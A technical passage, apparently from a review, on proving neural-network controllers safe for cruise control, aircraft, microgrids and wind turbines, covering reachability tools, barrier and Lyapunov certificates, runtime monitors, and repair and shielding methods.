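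The methods struggle on the competition's harder problems. In a spacecraft-docking task, simulations looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew too large to be useful, and no tool solved the full problem. A controller that balances a pole on a cart issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second proof has to cover 500 commands. Only CORA completed that proof, and only after the starting range of each of the four variables was reduced to 40 percent of its original size, which left under 3 percent of the original set.

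### CLIPPER

CLIPPER, a method from September 2026, searches for a proof over the plant and the network together. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain how it works:

1. It links a copy of the network and a copy of the plant's equations for every time step into one long calculation.
2. It encloses each curved part of this calculation between flat surfaces, whether the curve belongs to the plant or the network.
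3. It passes the resulting linear bounds through the calculation. If they prove the requirement, that part of the problem is finished.
4. If they don't, and it finds no counterexample, it splits the problem and tries again. It can split the range of a state variable, even at an intermediate step, or the input range of one unit in the network. It estimates which split would tighten the bounds most, and a graphics processor handles many parts at once.

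By default, CLIPPER computes a simple box at each step and discards the links between variables. It restores them only at steps where the box is too loose to prove the requirement.

In cruise control, the plant's only nonlinear terms are the two for air drag. For speeds v between 30 and 32 m/s, v² lies between 62v − 961 and 62v − 960. The drag terms multiply v² by 0.0001, so the gap between these bounds adds negligible uncertainty, and the plant's reachable states are easy to compute.

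| Tool | Time for discrete-time cruise control (s) |
|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 0.5 |
| immrax | 10.0 |
| OvertPoly | 12.0 |
| CORA | 60.4 |
| OVERTVerify | 111.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | inconclusive |

CLIPPER was 20 times as fast as the next-fastest tool, but these times are not comparable with those from the competition. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous equations with discrete steps of 0.1 seconds, and they had to modify CROWN-Reach to handle them. They also ran CORA at a less precise setting than its developers use for this problem, because it crashed at the usual setting.

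A proof for the jumping version is also weaker because it doesn't cover the moments between jumps and assumes that each car keeps a constant speed during a jump. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², that assumption misplaces a car by 1 centimetre per jump, or half a metre over the whole run. This error hardly matters when the margin is many metres, but it could invalidate a close result.

Across the 12 problems taken from the 2025 competition, CLIPPER produced a result for ten and CORA for eight. Four of the requirements were false, and for those a result means only that the tool computed the reachable set. CORA was faster on the three problems with turning vehicles, probably because CLIPPER's boxes suffer from the wrapping effect. CLIPPER never split a unit of the network in any of these tests. The plant caused most of the error, so the results support CLIPPER's treatment of the plant but provide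 little evidence about its ability to split both the plant and the network.

Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on an emergency-braking system that works from camera images, which a second network generates. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could neither prove nor refute safety in 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those, but nearly all of the 1,116 needed only a simple stopping-distance calculation that holds whatever the network commands. Proofs for networks that work from images therefore remain much harder.

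### Why turbines are harder

None of the 12 problems in the 2026 competition is a wind turbine. One obstacle is the rotor, because engineers usually store its power and thrust coefficients in two-dimensional lookup tables, which a verification tool has to enclose between simpler surfaces. Schuler and colleagues replaced the tables with polynomials in the GE model, but the polynomials are still strongly curved. The model also divides blade-tip speed by wind speed. When Kekatos and colleagues replaced that division with four linear pieces, the worst error was 0.70, about 9 percent of the ratio at which the rotor is most efficient. This error carries over into the power and thrust calculations.

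The classical controller also makes the analysis harder because it switches between five regions. The set of possible generator speeds will often cross a boundary between regions, and the tool then has to follow both control laws and either keep two sets or merge them into a larger one. Kekatos and colleagues' tool explored the torque controller on its own in 16 seconds, but they left the requirements for the whole turbine to future work. A neural torque controller would replace the switching torque law, but the rotor's curves and the pitch controller would remain.

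The horizon is also far longer, because the turbine requirements cover 600 seconds after a 30-second start-up. If a network issued a command every 0.1 seconds, the proof would have to cover 6,300 steps instead of 50. An over-approximation that grows by 1 percent per step becomes too wide by a factor of 1.6 after 50 steps and about 10²⁷ after 6,300. A controller that pulls states together strongly enough can stop this growth, but only if the tool's bounds capture that effect.

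Wind is the hardest part to describe because it may change at every step, whereas the lead car in the cruise-control proof has one fixed command. Kekatos and colleagues suggest allowing any wind speed between a minimum and a maximum, with a limit on how fast it can change. That limit is essential because the classical controller broke all four turbine requirements in the 2020 falsification competition, which had no such limit. No tool can prove a false requirement, so engineers first have to choose a set of winds that is realistic and that the turbine can survive.

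*Cyber-Safety Assessment of Wind Turbines* computes the states that a turbine and its pitch control can reach in a limited time, to find weaknesses that a cyberattack could exploit. There seems to be no published proof of this kind for a turbine with a neural-network controller.

### After the horizon

Teuber and colleagues argue that a guarantee lasting seconds is hardly sufficient for a machine that runs for much longer. An hour's drive contains 720 five-second periods, and the cruise-control proof covers one of them. Engineers could repeat the proof for the next period only if every state at the end of the first lay inside the starting set. Here the lead car ends at about 23 m/s, far below its starting range of 32 to 32.2 m/s. When every end state does lie inside the starting set, the proof has no time limit (see the next section).

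A turbine's 20-year life contains about a million 600-second periods. Even if the rotor speed returned to its starting range after every period, fatigue damage to the blades would keep accumulating. The GE model has no variable for that damage. A lifetime proof would need one, and would also have to show that an average period uses up no more than about a millionth of a blade's fatigue life.

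## Proof for unlimited time: envelopes, invariants and stability certificates

A proof can cover unlimited time without tracing every step. It has to show that whenever the system starts a control interval in a certain set of states, it also ends the interval in that set. The next interval then starts in the set too, so a run that begins there ends every interval there, however long the run lasts.

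### Invariants, envelopes, barriers and Lyapunov functions

Researchers use four related ideas in these proofs:

- An invariant is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside.
- A control envelope is a rule that lists every safe command in a given state, without choosing among them.
- A barrier certificate is a formula that gives each state a number, and uses it to prove that a set is an invariant.
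- A Lyapunov function also gives each state a number, but it proves that the machine settles at a target.

Suppose a car that can brake at a rate B is closing at c metres per second on a lead car that holds its speed. The useful invariant is the set of states in which the gap is at least the braking distance, c²/(2B). Under full braking, the gap and the braking distance both shrink at c metres per second. The difference between them stays constant, so a car that brakes fully can't leave the set.

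Any gentler command uses up some spare distance, and the envelope determines how much the car can use. The table shows this for a car closing at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s², accelerate at 2 m/s² and change its command every 0.1 seconds.

| Gap (m) | Commands the envelope allows |
|---|---|
| 9 | full braking only, which is already too late |
| 10.1 | braking at about 4.5 m/s² or more |
| 10.5 | braking at about 2.5 m/s² or more |
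| 11.2 | braking, coasting, or accelerating at up to 0.97 m/s² |
| 12 | anything |

In a grid example, a microgrid has an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and its supply may differ from demand by up to 5 percent of the system's power. A battery can supply or absorb up to 10 percent and takes a new command every 0.1 seconds. One possible envelope requires the battery to supply at least 5 percent when the frequency is below 49.3 Hz and to absorb at least 5 percent when it is above 50.7 Hz. Between those frequencies, the battery may do anything.

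The worst command in between is to absorb 10 percent during a 5 percent shortfall. The frequency then falls at 0.94 Hz per second, so it drops 0.09 Hz before the next command. A grid that was just above 49.3 Hz is therefore still above 49.2 Hz when the battery has to start supplying power, and from then on the battery at least cancels the shortfall. The range from 49.2 to 50.8 Hz is an invariant, provided the battery responds instantly and never runs empty or full.

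Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for a barrier certificate. Its value must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every forbidden state. Wherever the value is zero or more, the rate at which it may fall is limited, and this limit shrinks to zero with the value, so the value never becomes negative. For the car, the barrier can be the spare distance. If the limit in metres per second is ten times the spare distance in metres, a car closing at 10 m/s may coast only while it has at least 1 metre to spare. For the grid, the barrier can be the distance to the nearer frequency limit.

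A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every run. For the microgrid, it might be the square of the deviation from 50 Hz. The envelope above doesn't force this value to fall, since a battery can satisfy the envelope and still let the frequency vary between 49.3 and 50.7 Hz forever. Similarly, a car that keeps dropping further behind never crashes, but it doesn't settle at its following distance.

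### VerSAILLE: from a safe envelope to a safe network

An envelope alone does not show whether a particular network is safe. Teuber and colleagues connect envelopes to specific networks with a method called VerSAILLE, which they demonstrate on cruise control.

They begin by writing the car as a hybrid program, which mixes decisions made at separate moments with motion that continues between them. In the notation used here, it is

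( choose a; clock := 0; {gap′ = −c, c′ = a, clock′ = 1, while clock ≤ T} )*

The program chooses an acceleration a from those the envelope allows, resets a clock, and lets the cars move for up to T seconds. The star repeats these steps any number of times, so the program has no time limit. A proof about the program has to cover every allowed acceleration, because the program may choose any of them. It also has to cover controllers that run at irregular intervals, as long as no interval is longer than T seconds.

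Teuber and colleagues prove the envelope safe in KeYmaera X, a tool that checks proofs about hybrid programs. They prove that if the car starts inside the invariant, the gap is positive after any number of repetitions of the loop. Such a proof must show that every starting state lies in the invariant, that every state in the invariant has a positive gap, and that one pass through the loop leads back into the invariant. Full braking meets the last condition because it keeps the spare distance constant. Other commands meet it because the envelope allows them only if the remaining gap will still cover the braking distance T seconds later.

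A technique called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula about the current state and the new command. For the car, the formula holds if the command is full braking, coasting with enough room, or any other acceleration within the car's limits that leaves enough room. The formula contains no differential equations because its terms already account for the motion over the next T seconds.

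Finally, a verification program searches for a state inside the invariant in which the network's command breaks the formula. If no such state exists, a car controlled by this network never hits the lead car, however long the trip.

### Why a check on the network alone now suffices

A car can crash even when its network follows a sensible braking rule, if the rule ignores how the car moves. VerSAILLE derives its formula from a proof about that motion. When the car is inside the invariant and the network's command satisfies the formula, the envelope allows that command. The envelope's proof then guarantees that the car avoids a crash and is still inside the invariant when the next command is due, so the same argument applies to that command.

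The verification program therefore never has to move a set of states forward in time, so errors don't build up from step to step. If engineers retrain the network, they repeat only the last check and keep the rest of the proof.

In return, the check must cover the whole invariant, including states that no test drive would reach. Few networks give sensible outputs at every speed and distance, so Teuber and colleagues let engineers limit the check to the range they trained the network on. The guarantee then holds only while the car stays in that range. The cruise-control model also assumes that the lead car never changes speed.

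### Results for cars, aircraft and an airship

The formula for the car contains squares and products, which most network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm called Mosaic. It replaces each curve with straight pieces, passes the simpler problem to an ordinary verifier, and checks every reported violation against the original formula. For one cruise-control network, this check removed at least 1,306 false alarms, and over 5,000 at some settings.

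They trained two cruise-control networks, one with 128 ReLU units and one with 256. The analysis took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and how finely Mosaic approximated the curves. It covered gaps of up to 100 and relative speeds of up to 200 in either direction, using the demonstration constants described earlier. The larger network gave unsafe commands for about 3 percent of inputs.

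Teuber and colleagues retrained this network twice, starting about 13 percent of the practice runs in the regions where it had failed. The retrained network was safe except at gaps below 0.08 combined with low relative speeds, where they would rely on an emergency brake. They also tested four tools that compute reachable sets, using 0.009 percent of the same states. Only one succeeded, and it took 711 seconds to prove the car safe for a tenth of a second. Their own tool took 124 seconds to prove the retrained network safe for unlimited time, excluding the states left to the emergency brake. The other tools were built for short horizons, so the comparison mainly shows that they suit a different task.

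The largest networks in the study had 270 ReLU units and came from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They issue advisories to climb or descend, and the right advisory depends on the previous one. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from earlier research and examined encounters with an aircraft in level flight. The network was safe for two of the eight previous advisories. For each of the other six, the tool found thousands of unsafe regions in 3.7 to 5.5 hours. In one unsafe encounter, the network advised the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the two aircraft nearly collided six seconds later.

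A controller can pass long tests and still be unsafe. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space, including 72 regions with confirmed violations. Training drew each gust at random, but the dangerous cases required particular sequences of gusts. If a crash requires ten gusts in a row that each have a 10 percent chance, random draws produce that sequence about once in ten billion attempts. Real gusts are correlated, so the sequence could be far more common outdoors.

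### The highway-driving proof

Prebet and colleagues extended the method to a lead car that brakes and accelerates as it likes. They modelled two cars in a single lane and proved, for unlimited time, that the controlled car never collides with the other one if its commands stay within the envelope. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds, at irregular moments if need be.
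- Its brakes always deliver at least a guaranteed minimum, although they may deliver more.
- The other car may brake at any rate up to a known maximum, and may change its acceleration at any time.
- Neither car reverses or exceeds the top speed.
- The run doesn't begin in the losing set.

The main condition is that if both cars braked now, the controlled car as weakly as its guarantee permits and the other as hard as possible, their stopping positions would be at least a car length apart. The envelope also allows for the distance travelled before the next reaction. With the UN regulation's braking rates and reaction time, a car coasting at 30 m/s needs 33.2 metres between the bumpers, the same as in the earlier table.

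Prebet and colleagues also proved the opposite case, in which the controlled car is in front and has to accelerate away from a car behind. They reused the braking argument by describing both cars as seen from a vehicle moving at top speed, from which accelerating looks like braking to a halt. KeYmaera X checked each proof in under two minutes.

No trained network passed verification. The first, with two layers of 256 units, is the network described earlier that had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. It crashed in 99.6 percent of runs when the lead car made an emergency stop and the controlled car had only its guaranteed minimum braking. Verification took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs.

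Prebet and colleagues traced much of this to the simulator. Its other cars follow a model developed to study congestion and rarely brake hard, so training did not prepare the network for hard braking. The simulator also always gave the controlled car maximum braking power, although the written specification allowed less.

They trained a second, much smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, under harder conditions. Four in five training runs started inside the invariant, and the lead car had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop at each step. However, they simplified the task by fixing the braking power at 5 m/s². This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, but verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions, which led to the thousands of crashes reported earlier.

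The simulator again caused some of those crashes, which seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 cases with ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking lead car, the car crashed even when it braked fully from the start. The simulator moves cars in short time steps instead of continuously. If each step lasts a tenth of a second and uses the speed at its start, a car braking from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² travels 91.5 metres before it stops instead of 90, so a gap that is just long enough in the proof is too short in the simulation. With shorter steps these crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes that the network caused remained.

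Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They treated the written specification as correct wherever it disagreed with the simulator, but acknowledge that the model could be the faulty one in another project. The study proves that a set of driving rules is safe and that two networks break them. Engineers can use the same formula to check commands while the car is driving, as the next section explains.

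### Stability from the shape of the network

Grid researchers often take a different route. They restrict the shape of the network so that every version training can produce is stable. For frequency, a simple model shows how:

M·x′ = p − D·x − u(x)

Here x is the deviation from the nominal frequency, M the inertia, and p a lasting surplus of power. D is the natural damping from loads that draw more power as the frequency rises, and u(x) is the power that the controlled devices absorb. The frequency settles at a deviation x\*, where the right-hand side is zero. A suitable Lyapunov function is V = ½·M·(x − x\*)², and its rate of change works out as

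V′ = −D·(x − x\*)² − (x − x\*)·(u(x) − u(x\*)).

The first term is negative whenever x differs from x\*. If u never falls as x rises, then x − x\* and u(x) − u(x\*) never have opposite signs, so the second term can't be positive. V therefore falls until the frequency settles. The argument works for any surplus, inertia and positive damping, so engineers don't need to know these values as long as the network's response never falls as the frequency error rises.

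A network whose output rises with its input is easy to build. If it has one input and increasing activation functions, and training is restricted to weights of zero or more, its output cannot fall when its input rises. Kamal and colleagues cite earlier work that proves stability near the operating point for increasing responses and constructs a network of this kind.

A similar argument gives a result for voltage. In the usual linear model of a feeder, a matrix X describes how reactive power at each point changes the voltage at every other. Suppose each inverter measures its own voltage error eᵢ and lowers its reactive power at the rate uᵢ(eᵢ). With V = ½·eᵀX⁻¹e, the matrix cancels and leaves

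V′ = −Σ eᵢ·uᵢ(eᵢ).

This is negative as long as every inverter with an error pushes its own voltage back towards the target. The voltages then settle with any number of inverters, even if a line trips, because the result doesn't depend on the values in X.

However, this proof assumes that inverters adjust continuously. In the earlier example, ten inverters acting in steps doubled the voltage error at each step, even though each pushed the voltage in the right direction. For n identical inverters acting in steps at one point, each with a response of slope k, the voltage settles only if n·k·X is less than 2. The neural network's response must therefore rise, but no more steeply than a limit that depends on the grid's layout. With ten inverters, k·X must stay below 0.2, or below 0.1 if the grid must also survive an outage that doubles X.

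### The 2026 microgrid study

The microgrid model of Kamal and colleagues has four state variables, so a response that rises with frequency isn't enough to prove stability. They instead built a Lyapunov condition into the training. Their Lyapunov function is V = xᵀPx, a weighted sum of squares and products of the four variables, and training has to find both the matrix P and the network.

The curved activation functions are the difficult part. The output of the common tanh curve always lies between zero and its input, so the curve fits inside a wedge between two straight lines. If V falls for every curve inside the wedge, it also falls for tanh. Using the wedge in place of the exact curve turns the stability condition into an inequality between matrices, which standard solvers can handle. Training then alternates between adjusting the weights to imitate the expert's commands and adjusting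 the matrices to satisfy the inequality. A growing penalty reduces the difference between the two solutions until it is within a tolerance. Because the solutions still differ slightly, engineers should check that the final weights satisfy the inequality before relying on it.

Kamal and colleagues showed the value of the stability constraint in a simpler experiment, where they trained a linear rule to imitate the expert's response to one disturbance. Without the constraint, the rule kept the first dip within the limit, but the frequency then swung more and more widely. With the constraint, the frequency settled. The linear rule couldn't imitate the expert across disturbances of different sizes, but the network could.

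In the detailed simulation, the microgrid had two 2-megawatt diesel generators and three 1-megawatt wind turbines, and the lower frequency limit was 59.5 Hz on a 60 Hz system. A sudden imbalance of 0.75 megawatts lowered the frequency to about 59.35 Hz without the neural network and about 59.5 Hz with it. When two turbines each had their own network and used only local measurements, both generators stayed within the limit.

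In the four-variable model, however, some runs dipped slightly below the limit even though the closed loop was stable. The expert's runs just touch the limit, so a small imitation error can push a run below it. Kamal and colleagues reply that protection relays wait before they disconnect customers, and that engineers could train with a stricter limit. The stricter limit is better because it leaves room for error without changing the requirement.

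The simulated controller also differs from the one in the proof because it has a deadband that suppresses small commands. Kamal and colleagues added the deadband because the network never outputs exactly zero when nothing is wrong, but the matrix inequality doesn't include it. The diesel generators' own governors probably keep the frequency stable inside the deadband, but that has to be shown separately.

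### Stable but outside the limits

The microgrid's dips are an example of a general problem, which is that a stable system can still violate a safety limit. Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 2 seconds loses 10 percent of its supply, so the frequency starts to fall at 1.25 Hz per second. Suppose the controllers then make the deviation from 50 Hz follow the curve −1.25·t·e^(−t/2), where t is the time in seconds since the loss. The deviation shrinks to zero, so the grid is stable, but after two seconds the frequency is 49.08 Hz, which is below the 49.2 Hz limit.

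A Lyapunov function's value never rises along a run, so all the states with a value below some level form an invariant. If that whole set lies within the frequency limits, every run that starts inside it stays within those limits. In this example, one suitable function is V = 0.25·x² + (x′)². Its largest safe level set covers sudden losses of up to 3.2 percent of supply, while the grid can survive losses of up to 8.7 percent. The guarantee is valid but conservative, and a better-chosen function would narrow the difference.

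Li and colleagues show how to check a level set of V with their verifier, which accepts only box-shaped regions. For every state in a box around the target, the verifier must show either that the state lies outside the level set, or that the next state is still in the box and has a V lower by at least a fixed fraction. They also allow for disturbances that never stop. For example, if the controller removes 10 percent of V at each step and a disturbance adds at most 0.05, V never rises above 0.5 in a run that starts at or below 0.5. Engineers then have to check that all states with V at or below 0.5 are within the limits.

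### Where the envelope comes from

VerSAILLE requires an envelope, and finding one takes expertise. Methods that build safety into the network have a similar limitation. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) design a network whose commands satisfy a barrier condition by construction, but someone must first supply a valid barrier function.

This objection is mild for cars, because the braking-distance envelope is short and works for any network. Control researchers have published envelopes for other machines, and Teuber and colleagues reused existing results for the aircraft and the airship. They also point to CESAR, a program that derives envelopes automatically. The objection is more serious for a wind turbine, where engineers would first have to agree on the worst gust the envelope must allow for. For a large grid, they would have to agree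 on how every other controller behaves.

### Certificates in many dimensions, and checking them during operation

Some researchers train a second neural network to act as the certificate instead of writing one by hand. A verifier must then check this network over the whole state space, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, a simple check needs 10,000 points for the two variables of cruise control, 100 million for the microgrid's four and a trillion for a machine with six. Li and colleagues reduce the work with branch-and-bound, processing tens of thousands of regions in parallel on a graphics processor, but the number of regions can still grow exponentially.

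Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the certificate while the machine runs, only near the states it is about to visit. At each step, their monitor computes every state the machine could reach within a lookahead period, whatever the controller does within known limits. If none of these states is forbidden, the monitor proceeds to the next step. Otherwise, it finds the edge of the certified set and checks the certificate there. The certificate is a ReLU network, so it is linear within each region where the same units are active. Each check is therefore a small set of linear inequalities.

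They tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another, a problem with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to prove the smallest certificate valid, but had produced no result after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 units. The monitor took under 16 milliseconds per step on average. It found faults in the larger certificate in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds, and in 164 with a lookahead of 20 seconds.

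This guarantee is weaker than a proof before deployment because it extends only as far as the lookahead. A warning means that the certificate is wrong somewhere the machine could reach, not that the machine is about to fail. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks take longer near the edge of the certified set, and that a warning there may come too late for a backup to act.

These limits would matter more on the road. A car travelling at 30 m/s takes 10 seconds to stop when braking at the research model's 3 m/s², so the monitor would have to look at least that far ahead. In traffic, a collision is almost always possible within 10 seconds if the controller can take any action, so the monitor would have to check the certificate at nearly every step. We therefore can't tell from the satellite's timings whether the method is fast enough for a car.

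## Repairing an unsafe controller or overriding it in operation

When a test or a proof attempt reveals a fault, engineers can retrain the network, patch it only in the states where it fails, or leave it unchanged and override its unsafe commands while the machine runs.

Retraining is the easiest to set up, but it can change the network's commands in every state, so engineers have to repeat their earlier tests and proofs. A patch leaves most of the network's behaviour unchanged, but engineers have to work out which states need a new command. An override can also stop faults that nobody has found yet, but it needs a monitor that acts in time and a safe substitute command, which is hard to identify for some machines.

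### Why the last command is the wrong one to fix

Suppose a car is 25 metres behind a lead car that holds its speed, and is closing at 10 m/s. Once a second, the controller chooses either to coast or to brake at 5 m/s². A faulty network always coasts. For each second, the table gives the gap in metres, then the closing speed in m/s.

| Second | Original network | After one repair | After two repairs |
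|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25, closing at 10 | 25, closing at 10 | 25, closing at 10 |
| 1 | 15, closing at 10 | 15, closing at 10 | 15, closing at 10 |
| 2 | 5, closing at 10 | 7.5, closing at 5 | 7.5, closing at 5 |
| 3 | crash | 2.5, closing at 5 | 5, closing at 0 |
| 4 | | crash | 5, closing at 0 |

The network gives its last command before the crash at second 2, when the gap is 5 metres. Braking then would not prevent the crash, because the car needs 10 metres to brake. If the car brakes at second 1 but the network goes back to coasting at second 2, the crash is only delayed by a second. Preventing it also requires repairing the command at second 2, when the gap is 7.5 metres.

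A method that corrects one command at a time can avoid this trap if the losing set is known in advance. A short formula describes that set for cruise control, but Kresse and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is impractical for many other machines.

### How ReachECO finds the right moment

ReachECO, which Kresse and colleagues published in November 2026, can start from the crash condition alone. Its name comes from "engineering change order", the chip designers' term for a small correction to a finished circuit. It works like this:

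1. It computes the reachable set forwards from the starting states, one command at a time, and includes the states between commands. It stores the set as many small boxes.
2. If the controller's command could lead from some box to a crash, it tries other commands from that box.
3. If none of them works, it goes back one step and looks for commands that stay safe for one step longer. It repeats this until it finds some or reaches the start.
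4. It adds any box from which every command fails to a growing list of losing states, which later searches then avoid.
5. Once every failure has a safe continuation, a solver chooses one command for each affected region of states. Two failures may need different commands in the same region, so the solver has to satisfy all of them together. It prefers commands close to the original ones.
6. It adds these corrections to the controller and resumes the forward calculation from the earliest step they affect.

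If all the states reachable at one step lie within the set reachable at the previous step, that earlier set is an invariant and the proof covers unlimited time. ReachECO returns "unknown" if it can't find a safe continuation even from the start.

In the example, the first failure adds "5 metres, closing at 10" to the list of losing states. If that state had been on the list from the start, ReachECO would have rejected coasting at 15 metres without looking further ahead.

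The method requires a controller that divides the states into a finite number of cells and gives one fixed command in each. Most neural networks instead give commands that vary continuously with the sensor readings. Kresse and colleagues used differentiable weightless controllers. Engineers can train these by gradient descent like an ordinary network, but the result is a circuit of small lookup tables. The cruise controllers split each of their two inputs at 81 thresholds, which gives about 6,700 cells of roughly 2.5 metres by 5 m/s.

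This structure makes an exact patch possible. An added circuit detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the command. In every other cell the correction is zero, so the controller's behaviour there is unchanged. An engineer with an ordinary network would have to train a new controller with this structure before using the method.

### The cruise-control results

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise controllers. Before repair, each crashed in 12 to 33 percent of its 1,000 test runs. ReachECO repaired all five and certified them as safe for unlimited time, from starting gaps of up to 100 metres. This took about 2 seconds on average when the tool was given the losing set, and 19 seconds when it was given only the crash condition and could use only full braking as a correction.

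The table compares this with other ways of repairing a cruise controller. The figures are averages over five runs, except in the REASSURE row, which covers one network.

| Method | Type of controller | Given the losing set? | Certified safe? | Time (s) | States with a changed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | lookup circuit | yes | yes | 2 | 8% |
| ReachECO | lookup circuit | no | yes | 19 | 13% |
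| Retraining on the failures found | lookup circuit | yes | yes | 25 | 97% |
| Retraining on the failures found | ReLU network | yes | yes | 1,760 | 48% |
| Local patch (REASSURE) | ReLU network | yes | verifier could not read it | 88 | 1% |
| Retraining on the gap (STLGym) | ReLU network | no | no | 47 | 41% |

STLGym rewards the network according to the smallest gap so far in the run. Kresse and colleagues retrained a network five times this way and saved ten versions from each attempt. Every version still crashed in some runs that started near the edge of the losing set. Both methods that retrained on known failures did end with a certificate, but they had to know the losing set and changed the commands in many more states.

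The repair also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, but this is weak evidence that the cars drove better in other ways. A run loses 2,000 points for a crash, and about a quarter of the original runs crashed, so the penalty alone accounts for about 490 of the 1,427 points gained.

The result also depends on a plant that is easy to control. The lead car never changes speed, and the follower has the same unrealistic 100 m/s² brakes as in the model by Teuber and colleagues. With these brakes, a follower closing at 30 m/s can match the lead car's speed within three commands, but at the research model's 3 m/s² it would need 100. Without the losing set, ReachECO might have to look dozens of steps ahead. Even in the easy version, it had to look at least 11 steps ahead for starting gaps of up to 100 metres. For gaps of up to 30 metres, the repair took 163 seconds without a losing set and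 29 seconds when ReachECO built one during the repair.

The method did work on two harder systems. One, a simulated car that steers around obstacles, had no collisions in 1,000 test runs, but verification failed at the third step. ReachECO fixed this in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The test runs almost never visited some of those cells, which may contain rare real failures or may have been flagged falsely because of over-approximation. If the alarms were false, the patch slightly changes a controller that was already safe, but this is a small drawback given that the change allows a proof of safety.

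ReachECO also certified three controllers for the spacecraft-docking task, which no tool in the verification competition could solve. It certified them over more than 850 steps, in 15 to 65 minutes. These were new controllers of the required kind, so the competition's own network remains unverified.

### AutoRepair

Engineers who want to keep an ordinary network can correct its failed runs and retrain it on them. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) automates this. It finds when a run starts to violate its requirement. A genetic algorithm then searches for a short sequence of replacement commands that starts no later than that moment, removes the violation and stays close to the original commands. In cruise control, this usually means braking earlier. The program reruns the simulation with the replacement commands, corrects any new violation, and adds the safe run to the training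 data.

They collected 10,000 runs for each of six networks, repaired the unsafe runs, retrained the networks, and tested them on 1,000 new runs. The search usually finds several possible corrections, so they compared three ways of choosing one. The table shows the share of safe test runs for the two cruise-control networks.

| Choice of correction | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.4% | 84.1% |
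| Barely satisfies the requirement | 76.0% | 96.7% |
| Closest to the original commands | 97.9% | 81.9% |
| Random choice among safe corrections | 97.1% | 72.3% |

The choice that helped the second network most made the first one far worse. The first network failed in 26 of 1,000 test runs before the repair and in 240 afterwards, although every run added to its training data was safe. Lyu and colleagues suggest adjusting the retraining settings or trying another way of choosing. That is reasonable, but engineers then have to retest the network after every attempt, on runs that played no part in choosing the settings.

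Even the best cruise-control result leaves about one run in 50 unsafe, and the method does not prove safety. It is also slow. Correcting one unsafe run of the second network took over nine minutes, and correcting all 1,800 took nearly 12 days of computing time. Its main advantage is that it works with an ordinary network and any Simulink model, including plants that no verifier can handle.

### When the surroundings change

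A controller that has been proved safe can become unsafe when its surroundings change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with obstacles that appear after deployment and invalidate the machine's existing barrier certificate.

The method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old network and certificate everywhere outside it. Inside the box, it first tries to adjust only the certificate, in case the network already avoids the obstacle. If that fails, it adjusts the network and certificate together, and as a last resort it retrains both, only for states inside the box. It must then check that the old and new certificates' values match closely enough wherever the machine crosses the border, because two certificates can each be valid in their own region and still fail to prove safety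 for a machine that moves between them.

The local repair method restored safety for all five new obstacles, across four simulated machines, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases. Where retraining succeeded, local repair was 17.3 times as fast. The repaired controllers earned 16.2 percent less reward on average, probably in part because they now had an obstacle to avoid.

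Lv and colleagues focus on machines such as mining and inspection vehicles, which repeatedly pass the same new obstacle. They recommend an override for obstacles that soon disappear. On a motorway, an override is the only option, not a repair, because a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 600 metres in 20 seconds.

### The simplex architecture and shielding

The simplex architecture combines a neural-network controller, a trusted controller that can also run the machine alone, and a monitor. The network normally runs the machine. The monitor switches to the trusted controller if the state comes too close to the edge of a region from which that controller can certainly recover. Engineers have to prove that the trusted controller can recover from every state in the region, and that the monitor switches before the machine leaves it. They do not have to prove anything about the network, which may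 be of any size and may even contain known faults.

A car that is closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 m/s and can brake at the research model's 3 m/s² needs 16.7 metres to stop closing. If the monitor checks ten times a second and ignores the network's next command, it has to allow for the worst case, in which the network accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next check. It must therefore switch controllers before the gap falls below 18.4 metres. It should also wait until the gap is clearly larger, perhaps 25 metres, before switching back, or the car will switch repeatedly between the two controllers.

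A shield checks each command from the network and replaces only the unsafe ones. The envelope formula from the section on proof for unlimited time provides this check. If the network commands coasting, the shield can allow it down to a gap of 17.7 metres. The shield therefore interferes less than a simplex monitor, but it must check every command before it reaches the brakes.

Lyu and colleagues object that blocking a single command at the last moment may not prevent a violation. This is true of a shield that checks for a crash only one step ahead. By the time the gap is 5 metres and closing at 10 m/s, every command available to it fails. A shield that keeps the car out of the losing set avoids this problem because it acts while full braking can still prevent a crash.

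A ReachECO repair resembles a shield that engineers design in advance and build into the circuit. The repaired controller needs no monitor or second controller, but the repair corrects only the failures in the model that ReachECO analysed. A shield that runs separately from the network can also catch bad commands caused by a hardware fault or a later software update.

### Changing a command as little as possible

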